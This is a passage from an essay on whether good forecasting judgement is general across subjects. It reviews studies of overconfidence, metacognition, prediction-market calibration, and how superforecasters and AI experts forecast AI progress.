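Tournaments take months, so researchers have tried to find good forecasters faster. The latest version of *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* takes an hour and explains 75% of the variance in people's accuracy about many kinds of events. Earlier versions gave lower figures. The test combines reasoning tasks with some real forecasting questions. People who were more sensitive to base rates (how often something usually happens) tended to forecast more accurately, as did people who were better at revising odds in light of evidence, even among people of equal general intelligence.

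*Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes some of the data behind the project. In that study, 1,194 people completed a set of reasoning tasks and forecast 36 quantities that change over time, from economics, politics and popular entertainment. Scores on the tasks correlated at about 0.67 with forecasting accuracy, or 45% of the variance. The real forecasting questions in the newer test probably account for part of the difference between 45% and 75%.

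A few tasks provided most of the set's power to predict forecasting accuracy. One measures "denominator neglect", the mistake of preferring a 9-in-100 chance to a 1-in-10 chance because nine is more than one. In a pilot study with 170 people, scores on this task alone had a correlation of more than 0.5 with forecasting accuracy. The full set took about 103 minutes and reached a correlation of 0.70, while a 17-minute selection reached 0.61.

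The correlations are far higher than the roughly 0.2 found in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. All the participants forecast the same quantities, and an online sample probably includes some people who understand very little about probability, so differences between participants were easier to detect.

The tasks distinguish between weak forecasters much better than between strong ones. Merkle and colleagues found that most of the tasks gave more information about people below the average than above it, and a third of the superforecasters who took the newer test scored below its 75th percentile. These results give some support to Scott Alexander's suspicion that a general factor of correctness might exist only at the bottom of the scale. Atanasov and Himmelstein point out that IQ would barely correlate with accuracy in a tournament open only to people with an IQ above 140. Professional economists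 have likewise been selected by many exams in quantitative reasoning. Few of them would prefer a 9-in-100 chance to a 1-in-10 chance, so this test probably wouldn't detect whatever makes one economist better than another at both AI and inflation.

### When local knowledge helps

In April 2020, Gabriel Recchia, Alexandra Freeman and David Spiegelhalter of Cambridge University asked 140 British experts, including epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 members of the public to make four predictions about the Covid-19 pandemic's impact by the end of the year. The experts were more accurate, even than the quarter of the public who scored highest on a numeracy test. Skill with numbers did not make up for a lack of knowledge about epidemics. But even the experts badly underestimated the pandemic.

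The psychologist Igor Grossmann and many colleagues ran two tournaments in which teams of social scientists received past data on topics such as political polarisation, life satisfaction and racial bias, then forecast each month of the following year. On average, the teams were no more accurate than simple statistical models or the combined guesses of 802 members of the public. Teams did better when they had scientific expertise in the topic, and also when they used simpler models and relied on past data, which they could do for any topic.

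*Telling the future is hard* (2023) looks at how teams in these tournaments ranked on each topic. The team with the most first places won three topics but did rather poorly on life satisfaction, while another team finished in the top three on four topics. With so many teams and a dozen topics, luck alone could produce both results.

Two other studies found that seniority and involvement are poor guides to accuracy even within a field. In *Predicting experimental results*, DellaVigna and Pope asked academics to predict the outcomes of 15 versions of an experiment. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and no measure of expertise improved the forecasts. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a study in which doctors working on a clinical trial predicted its results slightly less accurately than outside observers did, though the difference could have been due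 to chance. Working on the trial may have made the doctors too hopeful.

Knowledge of a field probably improves forecasts a great deal up to some modest level and much less beyond it. This would explain why Tetlock's experts easily beat undergraduates but gained nothing from their specialties, and why epidemiologists beat the public while full professors did not beat their juniors. If so, the ministry should ask whether the economist had reached that level in AI. If, in 2022, the economist had never used a language model or read about how these systems had been improving, they were in the same position as Tetlock's undergraduates, and their olympiad forecast would mostly reflect ignorance of AI.

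### How far the result stretches

| Two records of the same people | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project, random halves of mixed questions | 0.74 |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition, earlier and later questions, paid participants | 0.54 to 0.66 |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition, earlier and later questions, volunteers | 0.36 to 0.40 |
| Tetlock's experts, resolution on short-term and long-term questions | 0.44 |
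| Tetlock's experts, resolution inside and outside their specialty | 0.31 |

Only the last row compares different subjects, and it has the lowest correlation. The groups and scoring methods differ too much to rank the correlations strictly, but the table does not support citing the 0.74 as proof that judgement is general.

The questions also resemble each other. Most tournament questions are about politics or economics and resolve within a few months, and a forecaster can often start from how frequently similar things have happened. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* leaves open whether its results would hold in other domains, especially ones where people have real expertise. Merkle and colleagues' participants made forecasts on many subjects, but they always had to judge where a changing number would go next.

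Predicting in 2022 when an AI system would win olympiad gold was a different kind of task, because forecasters had little history to extrapolate from and had to look years ahead. Good short-term forecasters may not be good at this. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's review of its tournament on catastrophic risks, lists the relationship between short-run and medium-run accuracy among the questions the institute hopes to answer as its 2030 forecasts resolve. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress in the early 2020s, despite their excellent records on world affairs.

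This evidence suggests that the correlation between forecasting skill on AI and on inflation is near the bottom of Tetlock's range or below it. A reasonable guess is 0.2 to 0.4, though no study has measured it. A correlation of 0.2 would halve the ministry economist's expected deficit on inflation to 0.2 standard deviations. With the long inflation record included, the estimate of the economist's skill would then be 0.76 instead of 0.71.

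## Is knowing how sure to be a general ability?

The guess of 0.2 to 0.4 is about accuracy, which depends heavily on knowledge. Calibration depends on it much less, because someone who knows little about a subject can give cautious odds. In 2022, an economist who had never used a language model could have put the chance of olympiad gold by the end of 2025 at 30% and added that this was mostly a guess. That forecast would have scored 0.49, which is poor, but about half as bad as the 0.96 for a 2% chance. The economist's overconfidence in giving 2% was a worse fault than knowing little about AI. If judging how sure to be is a single ability, that overconfidence is evidence about the inflation advice even if knowledge of AI and knowledge of inflation have nothing in common.

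### Overconfidence on unrelated tasks

Psychologists often measure overconfidence by subtracting a person's actual results from the results they expected. West and Stanovich (1997), in *The Domain Specificity and Generality of Overconfidence*, gave 123 college students a knowledge test and a game of sliding pennies into a target zone, and asked them to predict their performance before each block of turns. The students were overconfident on both tasks, but their overconfidence on one correlated only 0.07 to 0.24 with their overconfidence on the other.

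The students' reactions to feedback were more revealing. Those who kept overestimating their scores with the pennies after seeing their earlier predictions fail were significantly more overconfident on the knowledge test than those who lowered their predictions. So the ministry might learn more from what the economist said about AI in 2024, when the 2022 forecast already looked doubtful, than from the forecast itself.

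Bornstein and Zickafoose (1999), in *I Know I Know It, I Know I Saw It*, studied whether a trivia quiz could show how far to trust an eyewitness. Two people spoke to a psychology class at Louisiana State University, and the students answered 46 general knowledge questions, such as which animal ambergris comes from. Days later, the students answered 46 questions about the visitors, such as what colour shirt one of them wore. They rated their confidence in each answer from 25% (a guess among four options) to 100%.

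The 117 students got 31% of the general knowledge questions right with an average confidence of 47%, and 55% of the eyewitness questions right with an average confidence of 74%. Students who were more overconfident on one set tended to be more overconfident on the other (a correlation of 0.34). Average confidence on the two sets also correlated (0.33), but accuracy hardly did (0.09). In a second experiment, 96 students watched a film clip instead, and the correlation was 0.49 for confidence but only 0.17 for overconfidence.

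These results suggest that people are about as confident on one subject as another, whether or not they know much about it. Someone who feels about 75% sure of most of their opinions will be well calibrated on a subject where they are right 75% of the time, and badly overconfident on one where they are right 40% of the time. The economist could therefore be well calibrated on inflation and overconfident on AI while feeling equally sure about both.

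The highest correlations come from Klayman and colleagues (1999), in *Overconfidence*, who tested people on quantities such as life expectancy in various countries and found correlations of around 0.5 between tests. They also found little overall overconfidence when people chose between two answers, but a great deal when people gave a range they thought very likely to contain the answer. Moore and Healy (2008) report that ranges meant to contain the truth 90% of the time do so less than half the time. An economist who gave a range of years for olympiad gold would probably look more overconfident than one who answered yes or no, so the ministry should not compare a range on AI with a yes-or-no forecast on inflation.

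### Is there an overconfident type of person?

The evidence for a general trait is mixed. Li, Hale and Moore (2025), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, asked 381 baseball fans to predict the winners of ten games, solve ten abstract reasoning puzzles and guess the weights of ten people from photographs. On average, the fans expected to guess 5.4 of the weights to within ten pounds, but they got only 1.9. Yet the people who most overestimated their scores on one task were barely more likely to do so on another, with an average correlation of 0.12.

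A different measure gave a much higher average correlation between tasks, 0.68. The fans also estimated how widely other participants' scores would vary, and a narrower estimate indicated more certainty. The researchers subtracted each estimate from the actual spread of scores, which is the same for everyone, so the 0.68 shows that people were consistent in how much certainty they expressed, not in how well it fitted the facts. In a later experiment, Li and colleagues asked 242 people how sure they were of their own scores in several ways, including a seven-point scale, a bet of up to a dollar and a 90% range. The answers agreed little with one another, so an economist who sounds certain in an interview may still decline to bet.

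Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, reach the opposite conclusion. They accept that single measures correlate only modestly with each other, but by combining many measures they find a "core overconfidence" that is stable over time and appears across domains. It correlates with traits such as narcissism and open-minded thinking.

Both findings can be true because many tasks together measure a person's overconfidence much better than one does, just as a hundred forecast questions are quite informative about a forecaster and one is almost useless. If overconfidence on any two tasks correlates at 0.12, the average over twenty tasks has a reliability of about 0.73. A psychologist with a long set of tests could therefore identify overconfident people fairly well, but the ministry has only one task, AI. If the economist was 2 standard deviations more overconfident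 than average on AI, a correlation of 0.12 implies about 0.24 standard deviations of extra overconfidence on inflation, and Klayman and colleagues' 0.5 implies a full standard deviation.

### Feeling sure and knowing when one is right

Psychologists who study metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking, distinguish a person's general tendency to be confident from their sensitivity, which is how much more confident they are when they are right than when they are wrong. Sensitivity is the equivalent of resolution for judgements about one's own answers. A person's average confidence does not measure it.

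People who are good at a task tend to look more sensitive, because their right answers feel clearly different from their guesses. Researchers correct for this with two numbers. The first, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), measures how well a person tells two options apart. The second, meta-d′, is the d′ that would have produced the person's confidence ratings if they had used all the information behind their answers. Metacognitive efficiency is meta-d′ divided by d′. A person with a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1 has an efficiency of 0.5, which means their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones only as well as the confidence of an ideal judge with a d′ of 1.

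In *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* (2020), Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues tested 181 young adults in Grenoble on four tasks of 40 questions each. Participants had to remember pairs of words, answer general knowledge questions, judge which of two circles contained more dots, and add up the numbers and recall the letters in briefly shown strings such as 7A5N2. They rated their confidence after every answer.

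People's average confidence correlated between every pair of tasks, at 0.19 to 0.39. Correlations for efficiency were 0.05 to 0.25 when the researchers calculated each person's efficiency separately, but 0.28 to 0.69 when they used a model that allows for the noise in each person's estimate. The highest of these was between general knowledge and counting dots.

Mazancieux and colleagues argue that the model is more accurate with only 40 questions per task, and support this with simulations. But they built the simulated data from correlations the model had estimated, so the simulations show only that the model can find such correlations if they exist. The researchers had also registered a different analysis before collecting their data.

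Earlier studies had mostly found little connection between distant tasks. Mazancieux and colleagues discuss a meta-analysis of 19 experiments, most of them small. Sensitivity correlated at 0.55 between different perceptual tasks, such as seeing and hearing, but at 0.09 between perception and memory, which is hard to distinguish from zero.

Larger samples have not settled the question. *Psychiatrically relevant signatures of domain-general decision-making and metacognition in the general population* (2022) tested 473 people on two tasks. Their overall confidence correlated at 0.52 across the tasks, but their metacognitive efficiency correlated at only 0.09. *Metacognitive Ability and the Precision of Confidence* (2022) found a correlation of 0.37 between metacognitive ability on a memory task and on a learning task, with an uncertainty interval of 0.14 to 0.59.

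| What people did | Correlation in level of confidence | Correlation in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and memory of two visitors (117 people) | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| General knowledge and memory of a film clip (96 people) | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Four tasks in Grenoble, simple correlations (181 people) | 0.19 to 0.39 | 0.05 to 0.25 |
| Same four tasks, with a model of the noise | not estimated | 0.28 to 0.69 |
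| Two tasks in a general population sample (473 people) | 0.52 | 0.09 |

### How people learn to be calibrated

Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler showed in 1977 that when American forecasters gave a particular chance of rain, it rained about that often. Physicians are the standard contrast. In a 1981 study by Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead, doctors estimated the chance that patients with a cough had pneumonia. Of the patients they thought almost 90% likely to have it, only about one in five did.

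The usual explanation is that forecasters get more feedback than doctors. A weather forecaster states a probability every day, finds out within a day or so whether it rained, and does this thousands of times. A doctor rarely writes down a probability, and often treats a patient without ever learning whether the suspected illness was there. The doctors in the study may also have been expressing worry as much as belief, since missing a case of pneumonia is much worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray.

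Experiments on feedback give less consistent results than this contrast suggests. Bornstein and Zickafoose describe earlier work in which feedback improved calibration but not resolution, and other work in which it did the reverse. In their second experiment, before the eyewitness questions, they told some students that they had been overconfident on general knowledge, and told others that most people are overconfident. Both groups averaged 56% confidence, compared with 69% for students who heard neither message. Their overconfidence fell from 17 points to 6. But neither their resolution nor their calibration scores, which compare confidence with accuracy at each level of confidence, improved, and they became less sure of all their answers, including the correct ones.

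Regular feedback doesn't always correct overconfidence. *Unskilled and optimistic* studied competitive bridge players who predicted their results before each session and learned the true results afterwards. They knew how good they were compared with other players and remembered their past results without bias, but they kept predicting more success than they had. Bridge players lose little by being too optimistic, whereas weather forecasters have to publish their odds, and their employers can score them. That may matter as much as the feedback.

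### What economists can learn about their AI forecasts

Economists get a moderate amount of feedback on inflation. An economist who has forecast next year's inflation every quarter for thirty years has about 120 results to learn from, although many cover overlapping periods. Economists learn calibration from such results only if they attached odds to their forecasts, and many don't.

On AI, the same economist may have made three forecasts in a career. A forecast of "not for decades" gives no feedback for years, and then only one result. A doctor who never hears what happened to the patient gets similarly little feedback. The wording also leaves room to reinterpret a failure, for instance by saying that olympiad problems turned out not to need real reasoning.

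This kind of misplaced confidence should do the most damage on other subjects where the economist has had little feedback. Advice on a new kind of tax, for example, would suffer more than advice on next quarter's prices.

### Calibration by subject in prediction markets

No study has compared the same economists' calibration on AI and on inflation, but prediction markets show how much calibration can vary by subject. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents is roughly a forecast of 70%. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) analysed 353 million trades on the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025.

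Le summarises calibration with a slope. Ignoring any general lean towards yes or no, the true odds of an event are the market's odds raised to the power of the slope. A slope of 1 means good calibration, a slope above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme. Kalshi's political markets had a slope of 1.83 between two days and a week before the outcome. A political contract priced at 70 cents in that period has market odds of 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.33, so its true odds are 2.33 to the power of 1.83, or about 4.7, which is a probability of about 83%.

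| Subject (Kalshi) | Last hour | 12 to 24 hours before | One week to one month before | More than a month before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Finance, including interest rates and economic indicators | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 |

Prices in politics were too close to 50% almost the whole time, and prices in most subjects were too close to 50% long before the outcome. Weather prices were too far from 50% in the last hours, perhaps because traders overreacted to the latest forecasts. Professional weather forecasters are very well calibrated but these traders were not, so the subject alone does not make people calibrated.

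Political markets also had the worst calibration but the best overall accuracy, with a Brier score of 0.119 compared with 0.156 for finance. Their resolution was much higher than in any other subject, which more than made up for prices that were too close to 50%. With perfect calibration and the same resolution, their score would have been about 0.095.

In Le's model, roughly half of the variation in slopes comes from estimation noise, so small differences in the table mean little. The finding that political prices are too close to 50% is firmer, since it also appears on Polymarket. However, the figures measure the calibration of markets rather than individuals, and different people trade on politics and on weather. The figures show that good calibration on one subject doesn't guarantee it on another, but they don't show how far an individual's habits carry over.

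### How firm the split is

How confident a person is seems to be partly general, with correlations between tasks mostly from 0.2 to 0.5. The ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones seems more specific to the task, but this is much less certain. Forty ratings give a stable average of confidence, but 40 questions give only a noisy measure of how well confidence tracks correctness, and noise lowers correlations. Some of the apparent difference may therefore come from measurement, and Mazancieux and colleagues' model suggests that much of it does. Most of the participants were students or online volunteers doing short tasks, and none of the experiments compared economists' judgement on their own subject with their judgement on AI.

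If the split is real, the ministry can correct much of what carries over. Suppose the economist's past inflation forecasts have a slope of 0.5, meaning the true odds are the square root of the stated odds. When the economist says 95%, or 19 to 1, the ministry should use about 4.4 to 1, or 81%. This doesn't change how the economist ranks outcomes by likelihood, so the ranking is as useful as before. No such correction can help if the economist's confident forecasts come true no more often than the hesitant ones, but the olympiad forecast is very weak evidence of that for inflation.

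## How did forecasters with proven records do on AI?

In 2022, real forecasters with excellent records answered almost the same question as the invented economist with the olympiad forecast. They gave the gold medal a lower probability than the AI specialists did, and hardly a higher one than the economist. If good judgement on world affairs carried over fully to AI, they should have given it a much higher probability than most people did.

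### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 forecasting questions and tried to change each other's minds. The tournament closed about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers.

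Four of the answers concerned AI. Three were scores on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions on long passages of text). The fourth was olympiad gold, which AI systems reached in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Likelihood ratio |
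|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average of the four | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

The last column divides the experts' probability by the superforecasters'. This likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one view over the other. If the ministry had thought the two groups equally likely to be the better guide to AI, the olympiad result alone should have moved it to odds of 3.7 to 1 in favour of the experts, a probability of 79%.

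A single belief about how fast language models would improve probably lay behind most of the four misses. If the correlation between the misses is 0.8, the four count as about 1.2 independent misses, and the combined ratio is roughly 3.4. Multiplying the four ratios together as if the misses were unrelated would give about 65, which would be nearly conclusive. The specialists probably did understand AI better, but the evidence for it is moderate, and they too thought olympiad gold very unlikely.

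If the ministry's economist meant a 2% chance by "decades", that forecast almost matched the superforecasters' 2.3%. The superforecasters gave the olympiad result only 1.15 times the probability that the economist did. A ministry that took the economist's olympiad forecast as a sign of poor general judgement would have to draw the same conclusion about the superforecasters, despite their records on world affairs.

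### How the same people did on everything else

Across all the resolved questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts answering in their own fields. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. Since the superforecasters trailed the experts on AI but were about as accurate overall, they probably did at least as well as the experts on the other subjects.

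On green technology, both groups were too optimistic, especially the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000.

In both fields, the experts expected more of the technology than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. One explanation is that people rarely specialise in a technology they expect little from. A ranking based only on AI questions partly reflects a general tendency to expect fast technological progress, just as a forecaster who always predicts extremes looks brilliant when one occurs.

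Individual forecasters of either kind failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that did not occur or quantities that move slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule either. A ministry that wanted better forecasts would gain more from consulting several economists than from dropping one for a bad remark about AI.

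The institute had also hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views on long-run dangers to trust, but the correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero. Participants who had forecast MATH scores and hydrogen prices well were no more or less likely to worry about extinction than those who had forecast them badly.

A question due in 2030 may separate the groups more sharply. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he does not, it will favour the superforecasters by only 0.99 to 0.91, or about 1.09 to 1.

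### Forecasts made since 2025

The tournament forecasts were made before most people had used a chatbot, so superforecasters might have done better after seeing what AI could do. In June 2025 the institute began surveying a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts, who include highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, staff of leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

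Experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, and where they differed, the experts usually expected more progress. Differences between kinds of expert were small and rarely statistically significant. Economists on the panel were not noticeably more sceptical about AI than computer scientists, although this finding does not extend to disputes about economic growth.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025, compared the forecasts with results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. He also checked his own forecasts, which were bolder than most but still too low on the two tests he examined.

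Another group did much better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores 421 people who answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI. Most came to it through social media and a newsletter, and nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience with AI. The table compares some of their forecasts with those from Todd and the panel.

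| Quantity | Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 421 survey respondents (median) | 40% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath score, 2030 | Panel's median expert | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems, 2026 | Panel's median expert | 14% | At least 33% |
| Longest software task done with 80% success, end of 2026 | Panel's median superforecaster | 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
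| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

FrontierMath consists of problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days, and LiveCodeBench Pro consists of difficult programming problems. The evaluation group METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a human expert.

The coding forecast went out of date fastest. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the panel's median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed in December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. One reader pointed out that this was five of fifteen problems and that earlier models had together solved three, so the gain was smaller than it looked. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025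 at 53%, which would make the forecast error even larger.

Todd attributes his errors to two causes. In early 2025 he could not tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he forecast roughly halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also expected scores to rise by similar amounts each time, but a steady rate of progress had been doubling them, so going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast better afterwards.

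The 421 survey respondents had fewer such problems, perhaps because most of them followed AI closely. Their median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath and on a set of machine-learning tasks. It was too high on one coding test (88%, when the result was 80.9%) and too low on a cybersecurity test (62%, when the result was 82%). Ajeya Cotra ranked third for accuracy and Peter Wildeford ranked 14th. Respondents who expected AI to surpass humans at every task by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later.

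So some people did forecast AI test scores well, but most of them had chosen to take a survey about AI, and they were looking only a year ahead. They expected AI companies' revenue to be $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion, and expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did. Their knowledge of AI seems to have helped them predict test scores but not revenue or public opinion.

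### Superforecasters changed their minds faster

The superforecasters later moved closer to the experts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey from April and May 2026 that repeated a question from the summer of 2025. Panel members rated the impact that AI would have by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which halved the gap between them.

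On some questions the superforecasters had come to expect faster progress than the experts did. Their median date for an AI system completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. General forecasting skill may show less in the first guess about an unfamiliar subject than in how quickly the guess improves. The ministry can check whether the economist's judgement has improved by asking what they think about AI now.

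The panel could show whether the people who were most accurate on AI are also most accurate on other subjects. The institute wrote that it was excited to identify the most accurate forecasters on questions like the coding one and see what they believed about other topics. It does not appear to have published an overall ranking yet, only comparisons of forecasts with results on particular questions.

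### Company leaders and the effects of AI

Leaders of AI companies were the only group Todd found mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Someone who read "six months" in their statements as six to eighteen months would have done well. In March 2025, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. The panel's experts were far more cautious, on average giving a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, the one closest to some of the company leaders' claims.

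AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 that many readers thought wildly aggressive, predicted that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic's was around $65 billion. Overall, though, Todd reports that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed.

The company leaders' record on AI is no reason to trust their forecasts of inflation. They had seen models before the public did, and they had a commercial interest in high expectations. Either would make them more accurate than most about AI in a period of fast progress without making them better judges of anything else.

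Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on employment or national income by now. Many people who underestimated AI's capabilities were therefore right about its early effects. An economist's forecasts about jobs are closer to their profession than their forecasts about olympiad problems, so the jobs forecasts deserve more weight in the ministry's file.

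### Almost nobody foresaw the mathematics

The largest miss was in mathematics, and AI researchers made it too. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, a December 2024 survey by AI Impacts, covered only people who had published at leading AI venues. Todd reports that the respondents' median date for AI solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute named those seven problems in 2000 as the most important unsolved ones in mathematics, and mathematicians had solved only one of them.

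The second solution came on 8 September 2026, when OpenAI published a proof, found by AI, that settles the Navier-Stokes Millennium problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI says it cracked Navier-Stokes, one of math's grand challenges*). The researchers' median forecast was 28 years too late.

The researchers' forecasts had not been getting closer to the right answer either. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. According to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, the respondents expected AI to solve a Millennium problem in 27 years, or about 2050. After another year of fast progress, the next group of respondents gave a date about four years later than that.

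Mathematicians were no better prepared. *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) collected their first responses after OpenAI announced solutions to more than a hundred other open problems on 6 October. Tim Santens had thought one of the results "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer was stunned to recognise a favourite trick from his own papers in the solutions to two problems that seemed unrelated to him.

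A median date can hide a lot of uncertainty, so it helps to convert the forecasts into probabilities for 2026. Assuming the same risk each year, the researchers' 50% chance by 2054 implied about a 4% chance by September 2026. In 2025, the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040, which is about 6% a year on the same assumption. Todd gave 7% for the period to the end of 2027, and calls this "woefully off".

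The assumption is crude, because most respondents would have put more of the chance in later years, which makes their forecasts for 2026 lower still. Wording also matters, since helping to solve a problem is easier than solving it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that researchers' answers change substantially with the framing of a question. For example, the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 50% chance that advanced AI would exist by 2060, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. In a follow-up survey that defined AGI as AI cheaply replacing all human labour, or something comparably profound, they gave it only 13% by 2070.

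Forecasters in 2022 also had little reason to think that predictions about AI usually underestimated its progress. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, had examined an earlier tournament about AI progress on the forecasting site Metaculus and found no overall bias in either direction. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares AI researchers' 2016 forecasts with what had happened since, and some milestones had arrived on time. Researchers expected AI to play poker well enough to win the World Series in 2019, and it did. They expected AI to explain its moves in a computer game by 2026, but it did so in 2022.

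### What a miss is worth when nearly everyone missed

Failing to foresee something should lower the estimate of a person's judgement only if people with good judgement were less likely to fail. Suppose that 98% of people with poor general judgement failed to foresee the progress in mathematics, and that 85% of people with good judgement failed too. People with poor judgement were then only 1.15 times as likely to fail. If the ministry had thought the economist equally likely to have good or poor judgement, the failure should lower its estimate of the chance of good judgement from 50% to 46%.

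A correct forecast would be much more informative. On the same invented figures, 15% of good judges foresaw the progress and 2% of poor ones did. Good judges were therefore 7.5 times as likely to be right, and a correct forecast raises the chance that the forecaster is a good judge from 50% to 88%. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who predicted it, in July 2025. Even then, the ministry should check what else the forecaster predicted. If they expected every technology to arrive early, the ratio would be close to 1 instead of 7.5, because a poor judge with the same habit would almost certainly have been right about AI too.

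The 85% is a guess, but the results of the superforecasters, the AI researchers and the mathematicians all suggest that it should be high. It should also vary from question to question. People who followed AI closely mostly came near the result on FrontierMath in 2025, so a large miss by one of them would be stronger evidence against that person than the same miss by an economist who had barely looked at AI.

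### Whether the size of the miss helps

Critics can correctly reply that counting hits and misses ignores how much people missed by. Among the experts on the panel, a quarter gave more than an 81% chance to the Millennium forecast for 2040, and a quarter gave less than 30%. If the chance is the same each year, those figures work out to about 10% and 2% for the first year, so the most hopeful quarter gave what happened at least four times the probability that the least hopeful quarter did. That ratio is larger than any in the table of tournament results.

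What these results imply about other subjects depends on the same quantities as before. Four AI questions with a correlation of 0.8 between their errors have a reliability of only about 0.14. With a cross-domain correlation of 0.3, we should expect someone who scored one standard deviation below average on AI to score about 0.11 standard deviations below average on inflation. For someone two standard deviations below average on AI, the expected deficit is 0.22. The tournament supports small figures like these, since the superforecasters matched the experts overall despite their larger misses on AI.

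How far off a forecast was matters most when the forecaster had all but ruled out what happened. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". If a phrase like that meant a probability of 0.5%, Todd's 7% was 14 times as high and so a better forecast, though still badly wrong. Few people who knew how poorly the pace of AI was understood could have justified 0.5%. A dismissal that strong suggests overconfidence as well as ignorance of AI, and overconfidence carries over between subjects at least a little.

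But most commentators, including the ministry's economist, never gave a number. The economist's "decades" was a remark in an interview, and it could just as fairly mean a 5% chance of olympiad gold by the end of 2025 as a 2% chance. If it meant 5%, the economist did more than twice as well as the superforecasters.

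## Where do economists and AI specialists disagree, and who has been right so far?

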